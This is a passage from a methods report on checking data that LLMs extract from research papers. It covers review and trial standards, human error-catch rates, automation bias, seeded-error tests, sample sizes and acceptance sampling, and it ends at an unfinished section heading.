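The 200-paper job resembles a systematic review, in which researchers collect and combine all the studies on a question. Four organisations that set standards for such reviews issued a joint position on AI in 2025. They are Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence.

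Their position allows reviewers to use AI if they can show that it does not undermine the rigour of the review. Reviewers remain responsible for the result, must keep people overseeing the AI, and should report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements. The four bodies also support RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), a set of recommendations for reviewers, developers of AI tools, and organisations that publish or fund reviews. Neither the position nor RAISE sets the share of extracted values that a person must check.

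Cochrane's older, more specific standards for its own reviews require at least two people to extract outcome data independently from each study, and strongly encourage the same for descriptive items such as a trial's setting. This is a form of full checking, although the two people compare their extractions with each other and return to the paper mainly when they disagree.

Having one person check an LLM's extraction does not clearly meet a standard that calls for two people. A reviewer who wants to replace one of them with an LLM has to justify the change. The best justification would be a test on papers like those in the review, because accuracy varies so much between sets of papers.

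### What is binding

Little of this is law. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation requires sponsors to monitor their trials adequately and to take ICH's guideline into account, but it lets them decide how much monitoring to do based on an assessment of the trial's characteristics. American regulations require sponsors to ensure proper monitoring. Neither specifies how much source data verification sponsors must do.

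The FDA's guidance documents are recommendations. The agency states that "should" in them means something is suggested or recommended but not required, and sponsors can use another approach that satisfies the law. The EU's manufacturing guide has a similar status, since it helps companies interpret EU legislation, which sets the binding duties (IntuitionLabs, 2026). Cochrane's standards bind only the people who write Cochrane reviews.

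A recommendation can still matter a great deal to a company, because the regulator decides whether the company's data are good enough to support approval. At the 2019 workshop, the FDA said its inspectors sometimes find serious data problems that break no regulation but may still make the data unacceptable. The agency had found that 19% of its inspection summaries included a call for further assessment of data quality or patient protection, and these were not necessarily the cases in which inspectors found serious violations. It told companies to worry less about violations and more about the quality of their trials.

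Funders can also demand more than regulators do, as the government funder of I-SPY COVID did.

Regulators have not set an acceptable error rate for extracted data, so a sponsor has to argue that its own limit is suitable. They also have not settled how sponsors should submit data on individual patients from ordinary medical care. The FDA is asking for suggestions, according to *FDA seeks input on addressing patient-level data challenges for RWD/RWE* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

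It is also unclear whether an LLM may do some of the checking. E6(R3) assigns monitoring to people not involved in treating the trial's patients at the site they monitor, and it allows them to use data analytics. It has no specific rule on using one LLM to compare another's output with the medical records. A sponsor planning to do this would be wise to ask the regulator before the study starts, as the FDA advises for other validation choices.

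## How many errors does a checker miss?

A checker who looks at every value often misses a fifth or more of the errors, and people in some experiments missed over half. Checking all 10,000 values in the 200-paper table would therefore still leave some wrong. The catch rate, the share of errors that a checker finds and corrects, depends on the kind of error, how rare errors are, and what the checker sees next to the value.

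### Nobody knows the catch rate of SDV

Trials relied on SDV for decades without measuring how many errors it missed. Hamidi and colleagues searched for such measurements up to October 2022 and found 28 articles on the quality of SDV, 16 of which reported numbers. None gave an absolute measure of its accuracy. The studies compared one way of checking with another, for example by counting the problems one method missed and the other found, so errors that both missed did not appear in the results. One study treated full SDV as the gold standard while acknowledging that errors remain in fully verified data.

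Hamidi and colleagues find it ironic that trials must keep calibration records for every device they use but not for the people who check the data. They suspect that source data verification (SDV) misses many errors, because finding the right value in a medical record takes much the same mental work as extracting it.

Garza and colleagues cite error rates of 16.4% to 30.0% for human inspection in other fields. If those errors are all misses, the catch rate is between 70% and 84%. These figures are only a rough guide to data checking, since the tasks were different.

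### Calculating how many errors remain

Let p be the error rate before checking, c the coverage and s the catch rate. If the checker picks values at random, a share c of the errors will be among them, and the checker will correct a share s of those. Checking therefore removes a share c × s of all the errors, which gives

residual error rate = p × (1 − c × s)

Suppose that 9% of an LLM's values are wrong, as in the heart registry test, and that the checker catches 80% of the errors in the values they check. Checking everything leaves 9% × (1 − 0.8) = 1.8% of values wrong. Checking a random 20% leaves 9% × (1 − 0.2 × 0.8) = 7.56% wrong. The table shows the same calculation for 10,000 values and adds a data set with far fewer errors, similar to those in the closed trials.

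| Error rate before checking | Coverage | Catch rate | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 100% | 80% | 900 | 180 |
| 9% | 20% | 80% | 900 | 756 |
| 9% | 100% | 50% | 900 | 450 |
| 0.5% | 100% | 80% | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 80% | 50 | 42 |

Checking everything instead of a fifth removes 32 more errors in the clean data and 576 more in the LLM's data. The difference shrinks when checkers catch a smaller share of the errors. Hamidi and colleagues suggest that if checking is unreliable, doing less of it may not make the data much worse, and that this is a reason why trials with reduced checking have looked about as good as trials with full checking.

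Checkers sometimes change correct values to wrong ones, which the formula does not account for. The table with 900 errors also has 9,100 correct values. If a checker wrongly changes 1% of those, that adds 91 errors to the 180 that remain after full checking.

The catch rate also affects estimates of the starting error rate. If the researcher checks 500 random values, finds 36 errors and has a catch rate of 80%, the sample probably contained about 45 errors. The estimated error rate is then 9%, rather than the 7.2% calculated from the 36 errors found.

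### A person checking an LLM's extraction

The largest real-world test, *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025), compared two ways of extracting 9,341 data items from 63 studies, within six systematic reviews that were already under way. In one, Claude extracted the data and a person verified them. In the other, people did everything. Adjudicators who did not know which process had produced each value then judged the differences.

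| | Claude, checked by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Recall (share of the available data that the process captured) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision (share of the extracted values that were right) | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The AI-assisted process was slightly more accurate and saved a median of 41 minutes per study. But about 840 items were still wrong or missing after a person checked Claude's work.

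By a rough calculation from the precision of 99.2% and the recall of 89.4%, about nine in ten of the remaining errors were missing values. The precision means that when the table contained a value, it was almost always right. The recall means that about a tenth of the data in the papers never reached the table. Someone who checks a table by looking up its entries has nothing to look up when a cell is empty.

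The published summary does not include Claude's error rate before the check, so we can't calculate what share of the errors the checkers caught. The error rate after the check was 9.0%. If the checkers had caught 80% of the errors, 45% of Claude's raw output would have been wrong, which seems too high. They more likely caught far less than 80% of the omissions. Gartlehner and colleagues used Claude 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced with much better models, so there would probably be fewer errors before checking today. Classifying errors and tracking time also proved difficult.

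*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports a similar result from a smaller test. Two medical researchers extracted data from clinical trial publications and saw an AI system's answers for half of the tasks. They were 85% accurate with the AI system and 80% without it, and took 83 seconds per task instead of 114. The gain in accuracy is uncertain because only two people took part, but they made many errors either way.

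### Trust in automated output

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on what an automated system produces. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, looked for it in a task very similar to checking extracted data. The 2,784 participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that an AI system had supposedly read from the table, and were asked whether the value was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

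The catch rate depended heavily on the type of error. People caught 82% of values with a slip such as two confused digits, and 77% of values that were in the table but belonged to another year or another category of emissions. They caught only 31% of values that broke one of the rules for what to count, although these rules were on the screen throughout. In another table, the value was correct, but recognising this took specialist knowledge of how companies account for electricity, and only 21% of people accepted it.

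People who liked AI and automation accepted more wrong values than sceptics did. Sceptics rejected more correct values, but were more accurate overall. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of people had no consistent effect, perhaps because it was only £0.75 or because people were already trying. It also didn't matter whether the first three values people saw were all correct or all wrong. If people had to type in the correct value after rejecting one, they rejected fewer values, both wrong and correct.

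These participants were strangers working for a small fee, and professionals may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine also tested experts on such tasks, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. A researcher who will publish the 200-paper table has more reason to be careful than someone paid by the task.

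Experts also miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted mistakes, and a similar share of omissions. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately changed. The experts caught 29% of the changes when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. They often disagreed with a planted rating but left their own unchanged, so the error went uncorrected.

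Checkers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. Participants often missed the defects yet felt very confident, because they had run generic checks that could not have revealed them. Some saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

### Persuasive explanations and source passages

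Many extraction tools show supporting information beside each value to make checking quicker. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested how this affects the catch rate. They took 15 answers that an LLM had extracted from three articles on wildlife conservation, replaced about 30% with plausible wrong ones, and gave them to 162 people to check. One group had the whole article. Another saw only the three paragraphs that a search program had matched to the answer. The last group saw only an explanation from an LLM told to justify the answer.

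| What the checker saw | Time per correct judgement | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| An LLM's explanation | 25 seconds | 41% | 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report. The explanation cut the catch rate nearly in half. At these rates, checking every entry in a table with 900 errors would leave about 240 errors with the article, 170 with the paragraphs and 530 with the explanation.

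This barely shows in overall accuracy, because most answers were right and accepting a right answer counts as a success. Accuracy was 86% with the article and 81% with the explanation. All three groups were also about equally confident.

The explanations were probably more harmful than necessary because the prompt told the LLM to defend each answer. Irons and colleagues suggest that explanations arguing both for and against an answer might do less harm. They also found larger differences between groups for answers that summarised or listed several points than for simple ones such as a study's location. For summaries, people were most accurate when they had the whole article.

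Other experiments support this. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged LLM answers to competition maths problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the LLM's reasoning. The difference could be chance, but the reasoning clearly did not help much. The paper also used LLMs as judges, and found that wrong answers from more accurate models tended to be harder for them to spot. In *HoT* (2025), highlighting the facts that supported an answer made students nearly 25% faster at checking it but more willing to accept wrong answers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an AI agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

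Showing the checker a passage from the source is safer than showing an explanation, because the checker then makes the judgement. The passage should be quoted word for word. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) found that people took up to three times longer to verify cited sentences when the AI system had reworded its sources more heavily. A quoted passage can still mislead if the right value is elsewhere in the paper, and if the LLM missed a value, there is no passage to show.

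### Rare errors and tired checkers

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have observed it in airport baggage screening and in reading medical scans. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average.

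The miss rate rose as the number of students voting went from one to seven, because they shared a bias towards answering "healthy". If each student independently catches an abnormal cell with probability q, a majority vote of three catches it with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), which is higher than q when q is above one half and lower when q is below. At a miss rate of 51.1%, q is 0.489 and the majority's probability of catching the cell is 0.484.

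Comparing a number with a document usually has a clear answer, unlike judging cells, so the effect may be smaller for extracted data. If it does carry over, the remaining errors will get harder to find as LLMs improve. Suppose a new model reduces the starting error rate from 9% to 3%, but the catch rate drops from 80% to 50% because errors are rarer. Checking every value would still leave 1.5% wrong, hardly better than the 1.8% before.

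Fatigue is another plausible cause of missed errors, but these experiments provide little evidence about it. In Epping and colleagues' experiment, students judged 960 images at the low rate. A second group judged the same number of images when 90% of the cells were cancerous and made the opposite mistake, calling healthy cells cancerous, so fatigue alone can't explain the misses. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the others, but they may have been losing patience or learning the task. Both experiments were far shorter than the 167 hours that a full check of the 200-paper table would take.

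### Having a second person extract the data

Cochrane's standards call for two people to extract outcome data independently, so neither can simply accept a suggested answer. Saldanha, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, cite an earlier study in which having one person extract and another verify led to about 20% more errors than double extraction, but double extraction took about 50% longer. The earlier study involved only four people and one review topic.

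Saldanha and colleagues designed a randomised trial to get better evidence. They added software that let the first person mark each value's place in the paper for the second person to see. In the completed trial, 26 pairs each extracted data from six articles.

| Method | Items wrong | Time per article, compared with ordinary verification |
|---|---|---|
| One extracts, another verifies | 16% | |
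| The same, with each value linked to its place in the paper | 17% | 20 minutes longer |
| Two extract independently | 15% | About 66 minutes longer |

Double extraction produced one fewer error per 100 items than ordinary verification, but took over an hour more per article. That may be worthwhile for a review's main outcomes, but hardly for every field. The links did not reduce errors, and people had to spend time creating them. An LLM can supply the links itself, so the 200-paper job may not require that extra time.

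Double-checking can also miss many errors. In *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), 100 postgraduate students extracted data from randomised trials and then went through a double-checking process. The extracted data contained errors for 65% of the drug trials before double-checking and 45% after it. For trials of other treatments, the share fell from 60% to 40%. Students are less experienced than most professional reviewers. The study also counted a trial as wrong even if several of its errors had been fixed, so the share of individual errors caught was probably higher than these figures suggest.

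Double extraction works by revealing disagreements, so it fails when both people make the same mistake. If two people each miss 10% of the values and their omissions are unrelated, they will both miss the same 1%. But some values are hard for everyone to find, and two blank cells look like agreement. Two LLMs can have the same weakness. In the knee-surgery test, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro failed on mostly the same fields.

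### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A researcher can measure the catch rate by planting known errors, usually called seeded errors, in the data before the check. For the 200-paper table, a script could change 50 values at random and save a list of the changes, hidden from the checker. If the checker finds 40 of the 50, the catch rate is about 80%. Afterwards, the script restores the original values wherever the checker missed a planted error.

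With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could reasonably be anywhere from 67% to 89%. If the table started with 900 real errors, checking every field would leave about 100 to 300 of them. Planting more errors narrows this range and adds almost no work when the checker is reviewing every field anyway.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) used this method on an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The system found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. In a separate set of 60 papers, it flagged 316 possible mistakes, and people confirmed 263. If it also finds 60% of real mistakes, those papers contained about 440 mistakes, or about seven per paper, of which it found about four.

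That estimate holds only if the planted mistakes are as hard to find as the real ones. In Beck and colleagues' study, people caught 82% of digit slips but missed most of the errors that broke a counting rule, so planting only digit slips would have overstated how many errors people catch. The planted errors should therefore resemble the LLM's own mistakes, including values from the wrong group or date. Some should be omissions, which the script can create by deleting correct values.

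Planted errors may also make checkers more alert. Epping and colleagues tested this on a website where people label medical images for prizes. A third of the images had known answers, and people learned after each of these whether they were right. In the remaining images, 20% of the cells were cancerous. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the known images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the remaining images but raised more false alarms. Planting more errors in a table with few real ones, and telling the checker which ones they missed, might have a similar effect.

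Epping and colleagues also asked people to estimate how likely each cell was to be cancerous. They averaged nine people's estimates and used the known images to correct for people's tendency to guess too low. The miss rate was about 9%, compared with 28% when nine people voted yes or no, with false alarms at about 3%. Few researchers have nine checkers, but one checker can still mark doubtful values for a second look.

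### LLMs as checkers

An LLM doesn't get tired, and it can catch wrong values reliably if it looks up every one. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written briefs with planted errors and could look up a limited number of lines per brief in companies' financial statements. It caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. Each figure comes from 25 faulty briefs. A single random lookup would have landed on the faulty line only 15% of the time, so the model was better than chance at choosing which line to check.

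Older models did much worse. In the test from *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, where researchers tampered with an extracted table, the LLM also approved nine of ten wrong publication dates, all seven wrong descriptions of a study's objective and three of four random pieces of text. Including the 40 misplaced cells, the table had 61 errors, and the LLM caught two.

LLMs still have trouble with omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would probably also increase as more systems are added. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports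 the same weakness in LLMs that judge AI-written clinical notes. Five kinds of remedy, including rewording the instructions and taking several votes, failed to make these judges usable for detecting omissions.

A researcher can instead have a second LLM extract the data from the papers without seeing the first LLM's table. The second LLM may return a value where the first left a blank, and a person can then settle the disagreement. To avoid automation bias, *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) also kept the person's judgement independent. People extracted every comparison from the papers first, GPT-4 checked their work, and a person reviewed each disagreement. Having people extract the data first gives up most of the time that AI extraction saves, so it makes most sense for a small number of critical fields.

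## How large must a random sample be, and what can it show?

If a random sample of 299 fields contains no errors, a researcher can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the table's values are wrong. The table's size hardly matters, but the checker must catch every error and the fields must come from many different documents. A sample can show how common errors are, but not which of the unchecked values are wrong. It can also help someone decide whether to accept a table or check all of it, and it can be used to correct a total or average.

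### When the sample contains no errors

Suppose a share p of a table's values are wrong. A randomly chosen value is right with probability 1 − p, so n randomly chosen values are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, a sample of 299 values contains no errors with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%. A table that bad would produce such a clean sample less than one time in twenty, so a researcher who finds no errors can rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

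n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For 99% confidence, the formula uses 0.01 instead of 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends this kind of formula for small trials in which no patient had a side effect, partly because it works for any confidence level.

| Claim about the error rate | Error-free fields needed, 95% confidence | Error-free fields needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
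| Under 5% | 59 | 90 |
| Under 3% | 99 | 152 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 459 |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of fields checked gives nearly the same limit at 95% confidence. At a minute per field, checking 299 fields takes about five hours and checking 2,995 takes about 50 hours.

A table can meet the target and still fail this test. A sample of 299 values will be free of errors only 22% of the time if 0.5% of the table's values are wrong, and 74% of the time if 0.1% are wrong. With an error rate of 9%, as in the heart registry test, the sample would contain about 27 errors.

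The formula also assumes that the checker notices every error. If the checker catches 80% of them, a clean sample shows only that the rate of detectable errors, 0.8 × p, is small. The researcher then needs 373 error-free fields instead of 299 to support the claim that the error rate is under 1%.

The formula does not include the size of the dataset. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a dataset of 5.5 million rows about plants, aquatic species and exotic pets. One person checked 100 records and found that the quoted passage supported the value in every one. The paper concludes that the true share of supported values is at least 96.3%, using a slightly stricter confidence level than the table above. The same result would have supported the same claim about a dataset of 10,000 rows.

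At a given error rate, a larger table contains more errors. A rate of 3.7% means 370 wrong rows out of 10,000 but more than 200,000 out of 5.5 million. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) raises this problem for AI-written documents when a reader can check only a fixed number of claims. If one claim in 1,000 is wrong, a document with 100 claims has about a 90% chance of having no errors, while a table of 10,000 values almost certainly contains some.

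### When the sample contains errors

In the earlier example, a researcher checked 500 of the 10,000 values and found 15 errors, or 3%. Another random sample of 500 might have contained 10 errors or 20. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible error rates, calculated by a method that would include the true rate in about 95% of samples. One good method is the Wilson interval:

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

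Here r is the error rate in the sample, n is the number of fields checked, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Fields checked | Errors found | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% to 3.7% |
| 100 | 3 | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| 500 | 15 | 1.8% to 4.9% |
| 2,000 | 60 | 2.3% to 3.8% |

With 15 errors in the 500 sampled fields, the full table probably has between 180 and 490 errors. Halving the width of that range would take a sample about four times as large.

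Many people use the simpler formula r ± 1.96√(r(1 − r)/n), but it fails badly when errors are few. If a sample contains no errors, the formula gives a margin of zero, which implies that the whole table is certain to be free of errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the formula for samples of fewer than a few hundred.

The simple formula is still useful for planning. For an expected error rate r and a desired margin of error E, the sample size is 1.96² × r(1 − r) / E². Schwethelm and colleagues assumed that 20% of the extractions from discharge summaries would be wrong and wanted a margin of 6 percentage points, which gave 171 patients for each section. The actual margins were between 0.3 and 3.8 points, mainly because the LLMs made far fewer errors than assumed. If the researcher with 200 papers expects 9% of values to be wrong, they need to check 787 fields for a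 margin of 2 points and 3,147 for a margin of 1 point.

### Accepting a batch or checking all of it

Sometimes the researcher only needs to decide whether the data are good enough to use, and acceptance sampling is a method for doing that. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig popularised it, and the US military used it to test bullets in the Second World War because testing every bullet would have left none to use, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page from the US standards agency NIST.

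A basic sampling plan has two numbers, the sample size n and the largest acceptable number of errors c. If the sample contains c errors or fewer, the checker accepts the batch. Otherwise, the checker can go through the whole batch and correct it, because checking records, unlike test-firing bullets, doesn't destroy them.

The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* examines a plan for checking 134 items from each batch of 1,000 and accepting the batch if no more than three are wrong. The plan rejects about 3% of batches in which only 1% of items are wrong (the producer's risk), which leads to unnecessary full checks. It accepts about 8% of batches in which 5% are wrong (the consumer's risk).

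The researcher could split the 200-paper table into ten batches of 1,000 values, sample n values from each, and fully check any batch that fails. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives the average number of values checked per batch as n + (1 − P)(N − n), where N is the batch size and P is the chance that a batch passes. It gives the average error rate afterwards as P × p × (N − n)/N, where p is the batch's error rate before checking. The second formula assumes that a full check corrects every error.

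| Error rate before checking | Chance of passing | Average fields checked, out of 1,000 | Average error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 163 | 0.8% |
| 2% | 73% | 372 | 1.3% |
| 5% | 8% | 933 | 0.3% |
| 9% | 0.1% | 999 | Almost 0% |

Batches that start with a 5% error rate end up cleaner than those that start with 1%, because nearly all of the 5% batches get a full check. The average error rate after checking is at most about 1.3%, whatever the starting rate. But real checkers miss errors, so the true figures would be higher.

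The plan saves a lot of work on clean data and almost none on data with 9% errors. A researcher who expects an error rate that high might as well skip the sample and check everything, or improve the extraction first.

A two-stage plan lowers the average number of items checked a little more, with almost the same risks as the single sample of 134. In the textbook's version, the checker starts with 88 items, accepts the batch if at most one is wrong and rejects it if four or more are. If two or three are wrong, the checker inspects another 88 and accepts the batch if the two samples contain four or fewer errors in total.

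A pass is weak evidence about the error rate. Three errors in 134 fields would pass, but the Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 0.8% to 6.4%. Published plans can provide even weaker evidence. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024) examined plans from ISO 2859-1, an international standard, and found that they had a low producer's risk and a high consumer's risk. Under the plans that combined small samples with lenient limits, a batch that only just passed was almost certain to be over the limit. Anyone relying on the data should therefore choose the consumer's risk first and use it to calculate the sample size.

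### Fields from the same paper

All these calculations treat each field as a separate piece of evidence. Fields from the same paper often contain errors together, because a confusing layout or a badly converted table affects many of them. The researcher then learns less from checking a second field in the same paper than from checking a field in a new paper.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strong this effect is. It is the share of the variation in errors that comes from differences between papers. It is 0 if errors are spread evenly across papers and 1 if every paper is either entirely right or entirely wrong. The design effect is the factor by which this clustering increases the variance of an estimate. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, for m fields from each paper it is approximately

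1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose a researcher checks all 50 fields in each of 20 papers, and the correlation between errors in the same paper, ρ, is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 1,000 fields carry as much information as about 170 independent ones. If 30 fields are wrong, a 95% confidence interval that treats the fields as independent puts the error rate between 2.1% and 4.3%. Accounting for the correlation widens the interval to about 1.3% to 6.8%.

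The effect is just as large when the sample contains no errors. If the researcher finds no errors in six complete papers, those 300 fields give only about as much information as 51 independently sampled fields. They support the claim that the error rate is under 6%, not under 1%.

The right value of ρ for extracted data is uncertain. In research on groups of students and patients, most values lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. At 0.05, the 1,000 fields would be equivalent to 290 independently drawn fields, and at 0.20, to 93. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) measured a similar loss on 946 documents by comparing samples of about 1,000 sentences drawn individually or as whole documents. Drawing whole documents cut the effective sample size by a factor of 1.6 to 3.1, but the test concerned a cut-off for sentence scores, not extraction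 errors.

Checking five fields in each of the 200 papers avoids most of the problem. It also takes 1,000 checks, but it covers every paper, so differences between papers no longer add uncertainty about this table. They still matter if the researcher wants to predict the error rate on future papers. But the checker has to open all 200 papers to find only a few values in each. Missing rows can only be found by reading whole papers, so it is worth doing that for a few papers as well.

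If the sample contains several fields per document, the researcher can allow for clustering afterwards. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which grow when results within a group resemble each other. Schwethelm and colleagues used a cluster bootstrap. They drew 171 patients at random from the 171 in the sample, allowing repeats, and calculated the accuracy. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results gave the margin of error, which was 1.5 points for past medical history. Treating all 2,761 judgements as independent would have given about 0.8, although part of the gap arises because two doctors judged some of the same patients.

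These corrections need a reasonable number of documents. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that clustered standard errors come out too small when there are few groups, and that pilot studies are usually too small to estimate ρ well. Someone who has checked only five papers should not rely on clustered standard errors or on an estimate of ρ from those papers.

Asking an LLM the same question repeatedly causes a similar problem. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open-weight models to judge the same answers ten times each. On the main test set, ten judgements carried as much information as one or two independent ones. Ten matching extractions from one LLM are far weaker evidence than ten independent confirmations.

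### Sampling some groups more heavily

A simple random sample may include very few of the values that cause the most trouble. If 400 of the table's 10,000 values come from charts, a random sample of 500 will contain only about 20 of them. In a stratified sample, the researcher divides the values into groups (strata) and draws a random sample from each.

| Group | Values in the table | Values checked | Errors found | Error rate |
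|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical fields | 1,600 | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| Values from charts | 400 | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| Everything else | 8,000 | 200 | 4 | 2% |

To get the overall error rate, the researcher weights each group's error rate by the group's share of the table: 0.16 × 8% + 0.04 × 25% + 0.80 × 2% = 3.9%. Dividing the 45 errors by the 500 fields checked gives 9%, more than twice as high, because the sample deliberately included a larger share of difficult values than the table does.

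The margin on the overall rate is about 1.7 points, the same as for a simple random sample of 500. But the researcher has now checked 100 chart values instead of 20, which is enough to see that all 400 need checking. A sample of only the values the LLM seemed unsure about can't be weighted this way, because it contains nothing from the rest of the table.

Strata are also useful when one column might be much worse than the others. In the records on software security flaws, all 19 errors that Nong and colleagues logged were in one of the twelve fields. To show that each of the 50 columns has an error rate under 5%, the researcher would need 59 error-free values from every column, or 2,950 in total. That is nearly ten times as many as the researcher would need to show that the whole table's error rate is under 1%.

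*Approach to machine learning for extraction of real-world data variables*, from the cancer-data company Flatiron Health, points out that a model can perform well overall but badly on one group of patients. The company therefore designs its test sets to be large enough to measure accuracy within subgroups.

### When to draw a new sample

An error rate measured on one set of extractions may not apply after someone changes the model, the prompt or the kind of document. *Automated Extraction of Cancer Registry Data from Pathology Reports* reports an extraction tool's accuracy on 150 cases before and after researchers revised its instructions. Accuracy rose from 85% to 92% for tumour size and extent and from 84% to 92% for cancer type, so a sample from before the revision would have overstated the new error rate. A change in the kind of document can also raise the error rate. Kataoka and colleagues'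 batch method did far worse on insomnia trials than on psoriasis trials.

The researcher should not estimate accuracy from the same papers used to improve the prompt. A prompt adjusted until it works on ten papers will probably do better on those ten than on the rest. Schwethelm and colleagues finished developing their extraction system before drawing the final sample and did not correct the errors they found, so the sample reflects the data they released.

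After finding a systematic error and correcting it throughout the table, the researcher needs a fresh sample to estimate the new error rate.

When only the model has changed, comparing the old and new tables can save work. If the two versions differ in 400 of the 10,000 values, the other 9,600 are as accurate as before. Checking the 400, or a random sample of them, shows whether the new model improved the table.

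### Errors in the reference standard

A sample measures accuracy only as well as the checker knows the right answers. *The Checking Problem* (2026) tested four LLMs on office tasks, and one of its answer keys was wrong. Two models lost marks for giving the correct answer, and a third appeared perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. All the automatic checks passed, and the error was found only because a result looked implausible.

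Flatiron Health has a method that allows for such errors. The company builds and sells data sets from cancer patients' medical records, and increasingly uses LLMs to extract the data. *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, a three-part framework called VALID.

The first part measures accuracy for each variable. Two experts extract the same data separately, and the company scores both the LLM and one of the experts against the other expert's version, the reference. The LLM's score alone would mix its errors with the reference expert's. Suppose the LLM and both experts are each wrong on 3% of values, and never on the same ones. The LLM will disagree with the reference on about 6% of values, double its true error rate. The second expert will also disagree with the reference on about 6%, so the comparison correctly shows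 that the LLM is as accurate as a person. But if the LLM tends to make the same mistakes as the reference expert, those mistakes go unnoticed and the LLM looks more accurate than it is.

The second part consists of automatic checks for contradictions and implausible values, such as a death recorded before the diagnosis. In the third part, researchers repeat analyses with the LLM's data and compare the results with those from human-extracted data or with established findings.

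In a study of 14 types of cancer, an LLM identified when patients' disease had worsened about as accurately as experts did. Estimates of how long patients lived without their cancer progressing were also nearly identical, according to a Flatiron announcement that 1stOncology reprinted. But matching a known result is limited evidence that the data are accurate. A replication of the cancer trial that Tudur Smith and colleagues studied would have passed with 29 deaths missing.

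Flatiron has a commercial interest in showing that its LLM-extracted data are reliable. Its own staff designed VALID and carried out tests such as the one by Ward, Qian and colleagues in *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer Real-World Dataset*. The method is sound in principle, and other teams can copy it. The company follows the rule about new document types. *A framework for evaluating performance of LLM-based extraction* (Flatiron Health, 2025) describes having two experts extract data again for patients in Britain and Germany, instead of relying on the American results.

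For the 200-paper table, the researcher could ask a colleague to extract the sampled fields separately, without seeing the LLM's values. How often the two people disagree shows how much of the LLM's apparent error rate might come from the reference.

### Correcting an average without correcting every field

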